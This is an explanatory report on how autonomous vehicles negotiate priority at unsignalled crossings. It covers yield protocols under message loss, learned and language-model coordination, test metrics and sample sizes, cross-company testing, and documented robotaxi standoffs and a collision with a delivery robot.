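Two agents that announce their plans at the same time can crash or deadlock even if both are honest, as the earlier section on messages showed. ETSI avoids this by giving the vehicles different roles before they negotiate. Each vehicle regularly broadcasts its *reference trajectory*, the path and speed it currently plans. If two of these conflict, traffic law decides which vehicle has precedence, and the other must adapt, usually by slowing down. The vehicle that has to give way may also send a *requested trajectory*, which it would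 like to drive if the other made room. The vehicle with precedence can agree by sending an explicit acceptance or by changing its own reference trajectory. It can also offer to make room without being asked.

To help vehicles decide whether to agree, the study suggests attaching a cost to each trajectory, from −1 for the best outcome for the vehicle to +1 for the largest concession it would make to another. Each manufacturer calculates these costs with its own formula, so two cars may give the same trajectory different costs. ETSI regards the costs as a guide to the trend. Comparing them could not settle a close case fairly, and a company that wanted faster trips could raise the cost its cars report for waiting.

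Traffic law does not always give one vehicle priority. When two cars with equal rights try to enter the same gap in a lane, ETSI gives it to the one that sends its intention first. Like "first come, first go", this rule fails when the order is unclear. If both cars send within a few milliseconds, or one message is lost, each can conclude that it was first. Mondal and colleagues use a roadside server to keep the order. Emergency vehicles come first, then the request with the earlier timestamp, and vehicle identifiers break any remaining tie. Two cars without a server could apply the same rule, as long as both requests arrive.

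If a conflict persists, ETSI's fallback is for every vehicle to slow down, regardless of precedence. This prevents a crash at the crossroad, but both cars may end up waiting.

### When a decision becomes final

A promise to yield is worth little if the sender keeps reconsidering it. Varma, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks*, let each car start with a changeable leaning and then freeze its decision:

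1. **Declare.** Each car announces which lane it is coming from and which it will leave by. From this, every car can work out whose path crosses or merges with its own.
2. **Lean.** Each car holds an "opinion" *z* between 0 (yield) and 1 (go). When choosing its acceleration, it multiplies the importance of making progress by 0.5 + *z*, so a car that leans fully towards going cares three times as much about progress as one that leans fully towards yielding.
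3. **Test.** Five metres from the centre of the crossing, the car broadcasts its arrival time and calculates when it would occupy the crossing. It passes the test if this period overlaps by less than 0.6 seconds with that of every crossing car that has already decided to go. Cars that will merge into the same lane need a margin of 1.5 seconds.
4. **Freeze.** A car that passes commits to GO until it has left the crossing. A car that fails commits to YIELD and reconsiders only when the conflicting car has left.
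5. **Spread.** The car broadcasts its commitment, which shifts the opinions of the cars that are still undecided.

The opinion follows the equation

τ · d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + ½(1 + tanh(*uI*)), with *I* = *a*(*z* − ½) − *bS* + *cP* + *dC*.

*S* is the pressure from conflicting cars committed to GO, *P* is the encouragement from conflicting cars committed to YIELD, and *C* is the influence of committed cars whose paths do not conflict. The weights satisfy *b* > *c* > *d*, so a conflicting car's GO counts most. The factor *u* grows as the car approaches and as its opinion becomes firmer. With τ at 0.1 seconds, an opinion can swing within a few tenths of a second. Undecided cars have no influence, which stops two of them from repeatedly changing each other's opinions.

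Only the test and the order of arrival decide which car goes, but the opinion affects how fast a car is moving when it reaches the test. The simulated cars started at 7 or 8 metres per second. A car has to slow down from that speed before it knows the result. At 7 metres per second it needs 4.9 metres to stop, even braking at the model's limit of 5 metres per second squared, so if it committed to YIELD at that speed it would stop almost in the middle of the crossing.

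Varma and colleagues simulated four cars, one on each road, measured the time until the last one had left, and compared it with the time under "first come, first served".

| Scenario | First come, first served | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All four turn left | 22.20 s | 22.25 s |
| Two turn left, two turn right | 17.09 s | 17.20 s |
| The same, with one car starting a metre closer | 17.09 s | 12.50 s |

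According to the abstract, the new method shortened times in every case with a real conflict, but it was slightly slower in two of these three scenarios. The large gain in the third came from a car that used a gap while another was waiting. That gain also depended on a one-metre difference at the start, so three scenarios are too few to show how often such gaps appear. None of the cars collided.

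Varma and colleagues did not test lost or late messages, and freezing decisions makes them dangerous. Before committing to GO, a car checks for conflicts only with cars it knows have already committed to GO. If two cars run this check at the same time, or the first car's GO message never arrives, both may commit to GO, and nothing in the protocol then makes either change its decision. A frozen YIELD is safe whether or not the other car receives it, but a frozen GO is safe only if the other car has already given way.

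### A manager at the crossing

An older design leaves the decision to a manager at the crossing. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed it in the 2000s, and many later systems for driverless crossings build on it. An approaching car requests a reservation and gives its expected arrival time and speed. The manager checks which parts of the crossing the car would occupy at each moment and reserves them if they are free. Otherwise it refuses, and the car slows down and asks again. A car without a reservation may not enter.

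When two cars arrive together, the manager breaks the tie by handling one request before the other, just as a coin toss visible to both cars would. A lost message causes delay. If a request is lost, the car sends it again, and if a confirmation is lost, the reserved slot goes unused.

Later researchers refined the timetable. Levin and Rey, for example, reserved the individual points where two paths cross, which lets more cars through at once. Varma and colleagues point out that serving requests in order works well enough for cars going straight but wastes capacity when many turn. They object mainly to the manager, since every such crossing needs the equipment and stops working as planned if the equipment fails. The scheme also works poorly with human drivers, who do not make reservations.

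### Why no number of confirmations is enough

Without a manager, the two cars cannot make sure they agree by confirming every message if messages can be lost. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed why in the 1980s, using the coordinated attack problem. In this puzzle, two generals camped on opposite hills win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

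The first general sends "attack at dawn". The second receives it and sends a confirmation, because the first does not know that the message arrived. Now the second does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and would attack alone if the first was still waiting for it. If the first general confirms the confirmation, the first becomes unsure again, because whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived.

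The generals can attack together safely only if they have common knowledge of the plan, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds one level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that if messages can get lost, no number of them can create common knowledge that the generals lacked at the start.

The same argument limits what vehicles can do at a crossroad. Suppose a priority rule lets agent 1 go first, and agent 2 is an ambulance that wants to reverse the order by radio. The designer requires that exactly one of them goes, whichever messages are lost. If every message arrives except the last, the sender of that message cannot tell it was lost and acts as if it had arrived. Since exactly one agent must go, the other must also act as if it had arrived, so the last message cannot change who goes. The same reasoning applies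 to each earlier message, so the outcome must be the same as when no message arrives. In that case agent 1 follows the rule and goes. Agent 1 must therefore go first whichever messages arrive, and the ambulance cannot reverse the order.

### Making a lost message cost time

The solution is to require only that the two agents do not both go, which is enough to make the crossing safe. If neither goes for a moment, it does little harm. The generals cannot relax their requirement this way, because if one stays behind, the other is defeated.

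One protocol uses this difference by letting an agent go only after it has received "I yield" from the other. An agent that has sent "I yield" stays back until the other has passed, so it needs no confirmation that the message arrived. If the message arrives, the other agent goes. If it is lost, both wait and the sender repeats it.

If the radio loses 20% of messages, each independently, the sender needs 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 sends on average. Repeating the message every tenth of a second means that losses add an average of 25 milliseconds to the wait. The first three sends are all lost in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases, which delays the message by at least three-tenths of a second.

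Suppose instead that one agent announces "I am going" and goes whether or not the message arrives, while the other also goes unless it hears the announcement. If the message is lost, both agents go and collide.

| Times the message is sent | Chance that none arrives | Result with "I yield" | Expected loss from collisions with "I am going" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Both keep waiting | 200 |
| 2 | 4% | Both keep waiting | 40 |
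| 3 | 0.8% | Both keep waiting | 8 |
| 4 | 0.16% | Both keep waiting | 1.6 |

With "I am going", an agent must send the message four times before the expected loss falls below the 4 it would lose by stopping. This assumes that each message is lost independently. If a lorry blocks the radio for a second, all four messages are lost, which causes a one-second delay under the "I yield" protocol but a crash under "I am going". Message loss also tends to rise as more cars share the channel, and Molina-Masegosa and colleagues found that the rules radios follow to limit congestion significantly affect how well vehicles coordinate.

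The "I yield" protocol also needs rules for when both agents send the message at once. Each then has permission to go but has promised not to. The promise has to take precedence, or they could crash. Both then wait, and a priority rule can select one, such as the car on the left, to send a second message: "I still yield, and I release you from your promise." If this message is lost, both keep waiting and the sender repeats it.

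The message also has to name its recipient. If one of three cars at a crossing broadcasts "I yield" without naming a recipient, the other two could both take it as permission to go and collide.

A car that has promised to yield cannot safely withdraw the promise just because it receives no confirmation. Suppose the other car confirms every promise it receives, and the radio loses 20% of promises and 20% of confirmations. After three sends, the yielding car has heard nothing in 4.7% of encounters (0.36³). In 83% of those encounters, at least one promise did arrive. If the yielding car now drove on, it would usually meet a car that had permission to go. It can avoid this by putting an expiry time in the original message, provided that the two clocks agree and the other car enters only if it can be clear of the crossing by then.

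The exchange works only if one agent is willing to send "I yield". In the crossroad game, a selfish agent would rather wait for the other to send it, and a message alone does not bind its sender. The priority rule has to determine which agent must yield and send the message, as traffic law does in ETSI's scheme.

### Learned driving over an unreliable radio

Instead of freezing a decision, a car can remake it many times a second. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, trained simulated cars to do this at a crossing without traffic lights, where half of the 90 vehicles had human drivers who sent no messages. The first car in each lane goes through the same cycle every tenth of a second:

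1. It builds its own picture of the traffic from the latest report it has received about each vehicle, however old.
2. It estimates from the recent movements of the human-driven vehicles whether they are about to enter the crossing.
3. A trained network proposes Stop or Go, and the car broadcasts this proposal with a timestamp.
4. The car ranks all the Go proposals it has received, along with its own, mainly by waiting time and queue length. It keeps its own Go only if this does not conflict with a higher-ranked one, and changes it to Stop if a human-driven vehicle might get in the way.

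If every car in the queue has changed its proposal to Stop and they have waited a long time, an extra rule can let one through to guard against deadlock caused by excessive caution.

| Method | Vehicles that got through | Vehicles in a collision | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 97.5% | 0.10% | 35 s |
| The same without exchanging proposals | 90.8% | 1.22% | 36 s |
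| Earlier controller for mixed traffic | 92.6% | 0% | 53 s |
| Rule based on time to collision | 100% | 0.20% | 97 s |
| First come, first served | 92.3% | 1.17% | 58 s |
| Every car goes | 70.0% | 6.56% | 30 s |

Exchanging proposals cut collisions by a factor of twelve, to 0.10% of vehicles. The tests covered 4,050 vehicles, so about four collided, too few to distinguish this method from the earlier controller, which had no collisions. In the crossroad game, a 0.10% chance of collision would mean an expected loss of 1, which is less than the loss from stopping.

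Fan and colleagues then delayed vehicles' position reports by up to 180 milliseconds and, in other tests, dropped up to half of them. Collisions and completions hardly changed, though crossing took longer. Losing or delaying the Stop and Go proposals had even less effect. Repetition probably explains much of this robustness. A car driving the 55-metre approach at full speed has about 40 chances to update its information. If half of the messages are lost independently, the chance of missing any particular five in a row is only about 3%. The tests did not include a blackout of a second or more, after which a car might still have an old Stop proposal from another car that has since changed to Go.

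Human drivers were a greater danger than communication problems. In heavy traffic with mostly aggressive drivers and sudden manoeuvres, such as unexpected braking or lane changes, 8.42% of vehicles collided, compared with 0.10% in heavy traffic alone. Automated cars cannot use messages to warn each other about a human driver's sudden change of mind.

There is less evidence from real hardware. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes vehicles that trained with random message delays and stayed stable when the real delays differed. Sharing positions and speeds also reduced the rate at which a separate safety program overrode their decisions, from 18.7% to 11.4%.

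### Letting language models negotiate

A fixed protocol covers only the cases its designers foresaw, and both companies have to adopt it. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) argues that ordinary language would remove the need for a common protocol, because any vehicle with a suitable model could interpret a message, whatever sensors and software it uses. But two models can interpret the same sentence differently. "I'll let you go after the van" doesn't specify which van or whether the sender has committed to anything. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) makes the related objection that technology companies' current protocols for connecting AI agents provide channels but don't specify what agents should communicate or how to make the exchange reliable.

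Time is a more immediate obstacle. The table compares several systems, with the distance a car covers meanwhile at 10 metres per second.

| System | What the time covers | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, assumed 6G radio | One decision using neighbours' messages | 0.15 s | 1.5 m |
| Qiu and colleagues, conventional radio | The same | 0.22 s | 2.2 m |
| Mondal and colleagues | Writing a short plan on the car's own computer | 0.27 s | 2.7 m |
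| Mahadevan and colleagues | A whole conversation between two robots | 2.8 s | 28 m |
| Cui and colleagues | Reasoning before one decision | 10–12 s | 100–120 m |

Cui and colleagues did not shorten their model's reasoning, so their cars would have passed the crossing before the model produced its first decision. The first three systems are much faster because they use small models or very short outputs.

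*SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a crossing where buildings or other obstacles block the view. A small language model in each car estimates which action is best. If the estimate is too uncertain, the car requests its neighbours' estimates and averages them, giving most weight to the cars nearest the danger. A car on its own crossed without a collision or other failure in 68.9% of runs. Using neighbours' estimates raised this to 83.5% with a conventional radio and 94.1% with an assumed 6G radio.

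When the researchers varied message loss separately, success fell gradually, from 95.3% with no lost messages to 85.9% with 20% lost and 76.9% with 40% lost. In simulations where each additional neighbouring car made the channel busier, success peaked at 92.6% with four cars and fell to 86.5% with eight.

The fallback in this design is questionable. If answers do not arrive within 200 milliseconds, the car relies on its own estimate, even though it asked for help because that estimate was uncertain. Cars that relied only on their own estimates failed in nearly a third of runs. A car that gets no answer in time should slow down instead, as the vehicles of Mondal and colleagues do. They keep their lane and leave a larger gap until a valid answer arrives.

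Mondal and colleagues also limit what the language model can do. A model on the roadside server approves, revises or rejects each car's plan, with at most one revision. A conventional program then rejects any plan that would bring two vehicles too close. This program does not check whether the model applied the priority rules correctly, so a model error could make the wrong car wait, but should not cause a crash that the program can predict. In simulated highway traffic, the system reduced dangerous proximity and unnecessary braking compared with "first come, first served". Mondal and colleagues did not test it at a crossing.

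Human drivers can also receive such messages. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to interpret other road users' intentions during an unprotected left turn. The car chose its manoeuvre and then announced it in plain words on an external display. In a driving simulator, the method outperformed conventional ones on safety, comfort and efficiency.

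*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that they make intentions easier to inspect, but that deployment still requires a shared picture of the situation, matched timing and separate safety checks. Sifakis puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around one in 100 million hours. For a car that negotiates ten crossings an hour, that is about one failure in a billion crossings. The best setting in the main comparison by Qiu and colleagues failed far more often, at about one crossing in 17.

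### Checking a promise against the brakes

The "I yield" protocol is safe only if the vehicle that sends the message then yields. A digital signature can prove which vehicle sent a message, but not that it will stop. In the Delft and Waymo simulation, a driver trusted a false signal until it was too late to brake.

ETSI has vehicles check that a partner is carrying out an agreed manoeuvre, using both their own sensors and the position and speed messages the partner keeps sending. The sensors are the better check. A car that falsely signals it will yield, whether through a fault or deliberately, may also broadcast a false speed, but it cannot easily falsify another car's radar readings.

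The check has to come early enough for the other car to stop if the promise is broken. Suppose two cars approach level with each other at 10 metres per second, both able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and one promises to yield. That car can keep its promise without braking until it is 10 metres from the crossing. The other car must also brake by that point to stop in time, so it would find out too late whether the first car was yielding.

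The protocol can require a yielding car to start braking at 20 metres, at a gentle 2.5 metres per second squared. After half a second it has slowed by more than 1 metre per second, which radar can detect. The other car is then still about 15 metres away and needs 10 metres to stop, so it has 5 metres, or half a second, to react. If it has also slowed to 8 metres per second, it needs only 6.4 metres to stop. Driving the last 10 metres at that speed adds a quarter of a second to its trip.

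Braking is also better evidence that a car will yield after it has promised to. Without a promise, a car may brake only because the other does. A promise assigns the roles in advance, so the car going first can hold its speed while it watches the other.

If the car with permission does not detect the other car braking as promised, it should stop. At worst, the other car was only late to brake, and stopping delays both by a few seconds. A car that no longer relies on the other's promise must still keep any promise it has made, because the other car may already be relying on it.

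## Testing a crossing system and reading its failures

A protocol that is safe in theory can still fail on the road, because sensors can misjudge distances and the other car may run different software. Whether a test reveals these failures depends on what the testers measure and which cars they test together.

### What to measure

A total collision count doesn't show which vehicle caused each collision. In some of the simulations in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the surrounding cars replay recorded human driving and cannot react to the tested car, so they sometimes hit it from behind. The paper therefore counts collisions caused by the tested car separately from all contacts.

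Near misses happen more often than collisions, so a short test reveals more about them. A common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving the space that both need and the other entering it. If one car leaves that space after 6 seconds and the other enters it after 6.8, the gap is 0.8 seconds. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes gaps below 1 second as high-risk, but describes the gap as the time between the first vehicle leaving the space and the second leaving it. A car 4.5 metres long travelling at 10 metres per second takes about 0.6 seconds to pass through a space 1.8 metres wide, so a gap of 1 second by that description may be only 0.4 seconds by the usual one.

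A deadlocked encounter has no post-encroachment time, because no vehicle enters the space, so testers have to detect it another way. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a deadlock as a circle of vehicles, each waiting for the next. Its program finds these circles without access to the cars' software. It records that car A is waiting for car B if A has stood still for a minimum time and B's predicted path conflicts with the path A was following. An ordinary queue does not count, because the car at the front is not waiting for those behind it.

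This method could miss a standoff like the one in Austin, where the Waymo reportedly kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to back out of its way. A time limit would catch it. Fang and colleagues count a run as a failure if the vehicles collide or any of them takes more than 40 seconds to clear the intersection.

Delay is the extra time a car needs compared with crossing an empty junction. Average delay doesn't show how the delay is divided among the cars. In the crossroad game, a rule that always favours agent 1 produces an average loss of 2 per agent per encounter, and so does a coin toss that both agents can see. Over 100 encounters, agent 2 loses 400 under the rule and agent 1 loses nothing, while under the coin toss each loses about 200. Testers should therefore report delay separately for each approach road and each company's cars.

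### A perfect safety record without moving

Two cars that always stop will never collide, so a test that counts only collisions gives them a perfect score. Fang and colleagues simulated seven planning methods at an intersection without traffic lights, and their results show a milder form of this effect. They varied the share of vehicles that were automated and connected by radio. When every vehicle was automated and connected, none of the methods produced a collision. But five of them succeeded less and less often as the share rose, mainly because traffic moved more slowly.

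Their own planner did better. It looks for an equilibrium by optimising one function for all vehicles, as in the potential games described earlier, and updates its estimate of each human driver's preferences based on how they drive. The last column of the table below assumes that the published success and collision rates describe the same runs.

| Automated, connected vehicles | Runs that succeeded | Runs with a collision | Runs that took too long |
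|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 62.5% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| 75% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| 87.5% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 100% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

Most of the planner's failures were slow crossings, which a collision count would have left out.

Operators have met the same problem on real streets. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo's Ludwick says that vehicles become disruptive when they are too passive. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) gives an example from a power outage in part of a city, when Waymo's cars overwhelmed remote staff with requests for guidance at traffic lights that weren't working. Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said afterwards that the cars should sometimes go ahead without an answer, treating the junction as a four-way stop and yielding to other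 traffic. This is compatible with the "I yield" protocol, because the missing answer is from remote staff and the car still has to yield to whatever it meets at the junction.

Crash statistics do not capture standoffs in which the vehicles never touch. This applies to the Waymo data that Alvarez cites, according to which the company's robotaxis were involved in 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles.

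### How much 50 runs can show

In the simulations by Schumann and colleagues, drivers with movement and signals had no deadlock in 50 level starts. The true deadlock rate could still be well above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with an observed proportion, has a simple upper end when there are no failures:

upper end = *z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. With 50 runs this gives 3.84 ÷ 53.84, or about 7%.

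| Runs without a failure | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% |

Fifty runs are still enough to detect large differences. The interval is 35% to 61% for movement alone, 11% to 33% for stop signs with "first come, first go", and 0% to 7% for signals. None of these intervals overlap.

Showing that collisions are rare takes far more runs. In the crossroad game, continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 0.4%, and it takes about 960 runs without a collision to bring the upper end of the interval that low. The target of roughly one failure in a billion crossings, derived earlier from Sifakis's figure, would require nearly four billion runs without a failure. Developers can't test that many crossings on real roads, so they also need proofs, such as the argument that losing an "I yield" message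 can only cause a delay.

Fang and colleagues ran 100 trials for each share of connected vehicles, so the difference between a 1% and a 0% collision rate is a single trial and could easily be chance. Over all six shares, their planner had 2 collisions in 600 trials and the next-best method, a simple car-following rule, had 21, a gap much harder to attribute to chance.

More runs narrow the interval only for the situations the testers included, so an engineer can learn little about a wet road from a thousand level starts on a dry one.

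### Cars that have only met themselves

Developers commonly test one automated car against scripted traffic, which can miss collisions between two automated cars. In an example from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle on a conflicting path. When a second automated car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same starting points and destinations, the two react to each other and collide.

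Their tool, EVITA, searches for such cases. It compares each car's planned path with the car's plan from a moment earlier. If the plan has changed markedly and another car, a traffic light or a sign is a likely cause, EVITA records an interaction. It then recombines and alters the scenarios over many generations, favouring those with many different interactions among few cars. Cheng and colleagues use a similar search for deadlocks, steering cars towards the same space at the same time. In tests of two driving systems, one of which let the cars communicate, their search found 188.2 deadlock scenarios on average, against 58.8 for the best alternative. These numbers measure how well the tools find deadlocks, not how often deadlocks normally occur, because the search deliberately creates difficult encounters.

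Tests with several cars can still miss failures if all the cars run the same program. Suppose company A's cars let the car on the left go first, and company B's let the car on the right go first.

| Car on the left | Car on the right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Company A | The left car passes |
| Company B | Company B | The right car passes |
| Company A | Company B | Both continue and collide |
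| Company B | Company A | Both stop |

Neither company would find a failure by testing only its own cars, however many tests it ran, but every encounter between a car from each company fails. A tester who always put company B's car on the left would see only deadlocks and might conclude that the pair was at least safe.

A crossing system can be tested against copies of itself (self-play) or against separately developed partners (cross-play). According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions that work only among themselves. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), simulated cars that trained only against copies of themselves crossed specially constructed intersections without collisions, but elsewhere they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

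*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a test of two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 deliberately trained on conflicting driving rules. One was trained on American rules, which required moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules that required moving left. When an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road, the pair failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations. The models are old and the conflict was built in, so the result illustrates how incompatible rules can cause failures but doesn't estimate the failure rate of commercial cars.

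Researchers have several ways to test programs with unfamiliar partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) pairs driving programs from separate training runs and also tests them among replayed human drivers. Its reported improvements held up in both tests. But the paired programs differ only in the random numbers used in training, so they are more alike than the programs of two companies. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) uses more independent partners. It has AI agents write programs for cooperative games such as the card game Hanabi, pairs programs that different agents wrote independently, and tests each pair in both positions. The agents are warned in their instructions that the program with the best score against itself may not be the best with a stranger.

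A similar test for robotaxis would require running different companies' programs against each other. Companies are unlikely to give their code to a competitor, but an independent laboratory could run sealed versions in a shared simulator. Three companies' programs form three mixed pairs, or six arrangements if each pair is also tested with the cars' positions swapped. For a single starting position, bringing the upper end of the confidence interval for the collision rate below 0.4% in every arrangement would take about 5,700 collision-free runs in total, which is feasible in simulation but not on a test track. The laboratory would have to repeat the tests after every update that changed how a car yields. Until such tests exist, a company can build stand-ins for other companies' cars, such as one that never yields, one that always yields and one that signals it will yield but doesn't.

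### Two small cars and a mislabelled crash

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) moved two kinds of planner from simulation to physical one-tenth-scale cars in September. The cars carried their own sensors and computers. One planner looks for a Nash equilibrium and treats the cars as equals. The other, a Stackelberg planner, assigns each car the role of leader or follower. Each car chooses an acceleration by predicting the next 1.5 seconds and updates its choice 100 times a second.

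The researchers ran each simulated case 100 times, without sensor errors. Before the physical tests, they checked the connection between the program and the car in a virtual copy of the vehicle.

| Planners | Simulation | Small cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, level start | Both stop for good | Both stop for good |
| Nash, unequal start | One goes first | One goes first |
| Leader and follower, level start | The leader goes first | The leader goes first |
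| Two leaders | One yields, according to the paper | Collision |
| Two followers | – | Both stop |

The last three rows match the crossroad game, with "leader" in place of "continue" and "follower" in place of "stop". In the unequal start on hardware, the cars' distances from the crossing differed by only 20 centimetres (1.2 metres and 1 metre).

Kataria and colleagues conclude that the two-leader case was safe in simulation and failed on the real cars because of noisy estimates of position and speed, but their data suggest that the simulated cars collided too. They report an average minimum distance of 0.023 metres (2.3 centimetres) between the centres of the two cars in simulation. A one-tenth-scale copy of a 4.5-metre car is 45 centimetres long, so at that distance the cars would occupy almost the same space. Describing the outcome as "yields" concealed this. Sensor noise may still have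 affected the real cars, but this case is poor evidence that it caused the crash. An automatic check for overlapping vehicles would have exposed the problem before the hardware test.

The tests also included a vehicle that ignored the tested car. When this vehicle drove at constant speed, the tested car yielded under both planners, even as leader. When the vehicle approached fast and then braked, the tested car moved off once the crossing was free if it was the leader. If it was the follower or used the Nash planner, it stayed where it was, which is another failure that a collision count does not show.

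The slowest decision took 0.76 milliseconds to compute, well within the 10 available. The collision shows that two leaders can crash, but Kataria and colleagues do not report how often they repeated each hardware test, so the safe crossings do not establish how reliably the other combinations work.

### A field test with real and virtual cars

Fang and colleagues tried their planner on full-size cars at a test site called Tongji Small Town. Each test combined two or three real automated cars with virtual human-driven ones, for a total of five to twelve vehicles. The planner updated its decisions ten times a second, and safety drivers could take over at any time.

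For comparison, an unnamed start-up's driving program first controlled two real automated cars as they met a car with an experienced human driver at an intersection. All three accelerated for about 8 seconds, came close to each other, braked abruptly and stopped at around 10 seconds. The human driver soon left the intersection, but the two automated cars stayed there until their safety drivers took over at about 24 and 35 seconds. One would expect this from two copies of a cautious program, though one cannot tell from the published speeds why the program waited.

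When testing the new planner, the researchers added three virtual cars. One kept accelerating when the planner had predicted it would give way, so the planner reclassified it as aggressive and slowed a real car to let it through. All the vehicles then crossed without a standoff.

The second test was harder because it had six vehicles instead of three, but easier because the human driver received the planner's recommended speed by radio. The driver considered speeding up, but saw several vehicles approaching fast and followed the recommendation. The comparison therefore does not separate the planner's effect from the effect of the advice. Only one encounter is described for each program, which shows that the planner can run on a real car and handle a stubborn opponent, but does not give a deadlock rate. The planner also relies on every vehicle near the crossing to report its position and speed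 accurately, which a competitor's robotaxi may not do.

### Robotaxi standoffs

Reports from public roads include encounters with unfamiliar partners, which these tests lack, but they contain much less information about what the software was doing. The video of the three-car standoff in Austin shows a Waymo and a Zoox facing each other, with the Cybercab caught up in it. According to 快科技, the account of how the cars moved comes from the person who filmed them. The report's explanation, that the companies' programs deadlocked because they could not negotiate priority, is an inference, and it quotes no company or vehicle log. One of the cars may instead have failed to recognise the gap that the Cybercab made, or been waiting for remote staff. Neither 快科技 nor Herger reports how the standoff ended.

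The photographs from early November show a Cybercab nose to nose with one Waymo, with another Waymo behind it. Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab, said online that the Waymo in front had turned right at the light into the wrong lane. The photographs were taken after the turn, so they cannot confirm this. If he is right, the problem began with a car entering the wrong lane, which no rule about who goes first would have prevented. Once the cars were stuck, they did need an order for getting out, because the Cybercab had no room to reverse until the Waymo behind it moved.

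Vehicles from the same fleet can still block each other. ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026) shows two Waymos doing so in Miami Beach in August. Miami New Times reported that the 21-second clip shows them motionless near Fifth Street and Alton Road while the person filming describes the traffic building up. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. The video in KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) shows two that appear to have touched and a third stopped while coming from the other direction. Zhou's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (2025) adds that one of the cars was apparently pulling out of a driveway. This standoff began as a minor collision, so the cars may have stopped because of the contact rather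 than because each was yielding to the other.

A company that controls every car in a jam could free them in a sensible order if its software supports this. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, published an analysis of an incident in which some robotaxis blocked others. According to the analysis, staff may have to free particular cars before the rest, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

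### A robotaxi and a delivery robot

The best-documented encounter between machines from two companies is a collision in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024. A Waymo vehicle turning right hit a small delivery robot made by Serve Robotics. The evidence consists of a video, statements from both companies and the crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator.

According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), the footage shows the robot crossing a street at night and reaching the kerb. It backed up a little to correct its position and had started towards the ramp when the Waymo hit it. The person who posted the video said the robot had crossed on red, but the footage does not make this clear. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the robot did cross against a steady "do not cross" signal, stopped partway and set off again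 as the Waymo was turning on green. Waymo told TechCrunch that its car had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard before hitting it at 4 miles per hour.

The sources differ on details. TechCrunch reported that neither machine was damaged, but according to Waymo's report, both were. Waymo's spokesperson said the robot was pausing at the kerb, but the report places it in the leftmost lane of the street. The report is the account of one of the companies involved, and its publication does not mean that NHTSA found either side at fault.

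The Waymo may have mistaken a robot adjusting its position for one that was giving way, which would be a real example of the misread movement described earlier, but neither company says so. A remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was Serve's practice at intersections, so this was not an encounter between two fully autonomous agents. The evidence does show that an agent that stops is not necessarily giving way, and that a tester should include a partner that stops and then starts again. The two companies told TechCrunch that they had been in touch to avoid similar problems.

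### Why the videos give no rate

A video can prove that a failure is possible and suggest a scenario for the simulator, but it cannot show how often the failure happens, because people film robotaxis that get stuck and ignore those that pass each other smoothly.

The number of encounters is also unknown. Waymo alone had nearly 4,000 cars on the road in August 2026 (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). If, for illustration, each met another Waymo in a tight spot once a day, there would be about 2,000 encounters a day, or 60,000 a month. One standoff video a month would then be consistent with a standoff rate of 1 in 60,000 if people filmed every standoff, or 1 in 600 if they filmed only one in a hundred.

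Operators could calculate the rate from their logs by counting encounters with other automated vehicles, stops longer than, say, 30 seconds, and cases in which staff had to help. Crash reports like the one on the delivery robot will not provide these figures, since most standoffs involve no crash.

### Should companies have to coordinate?

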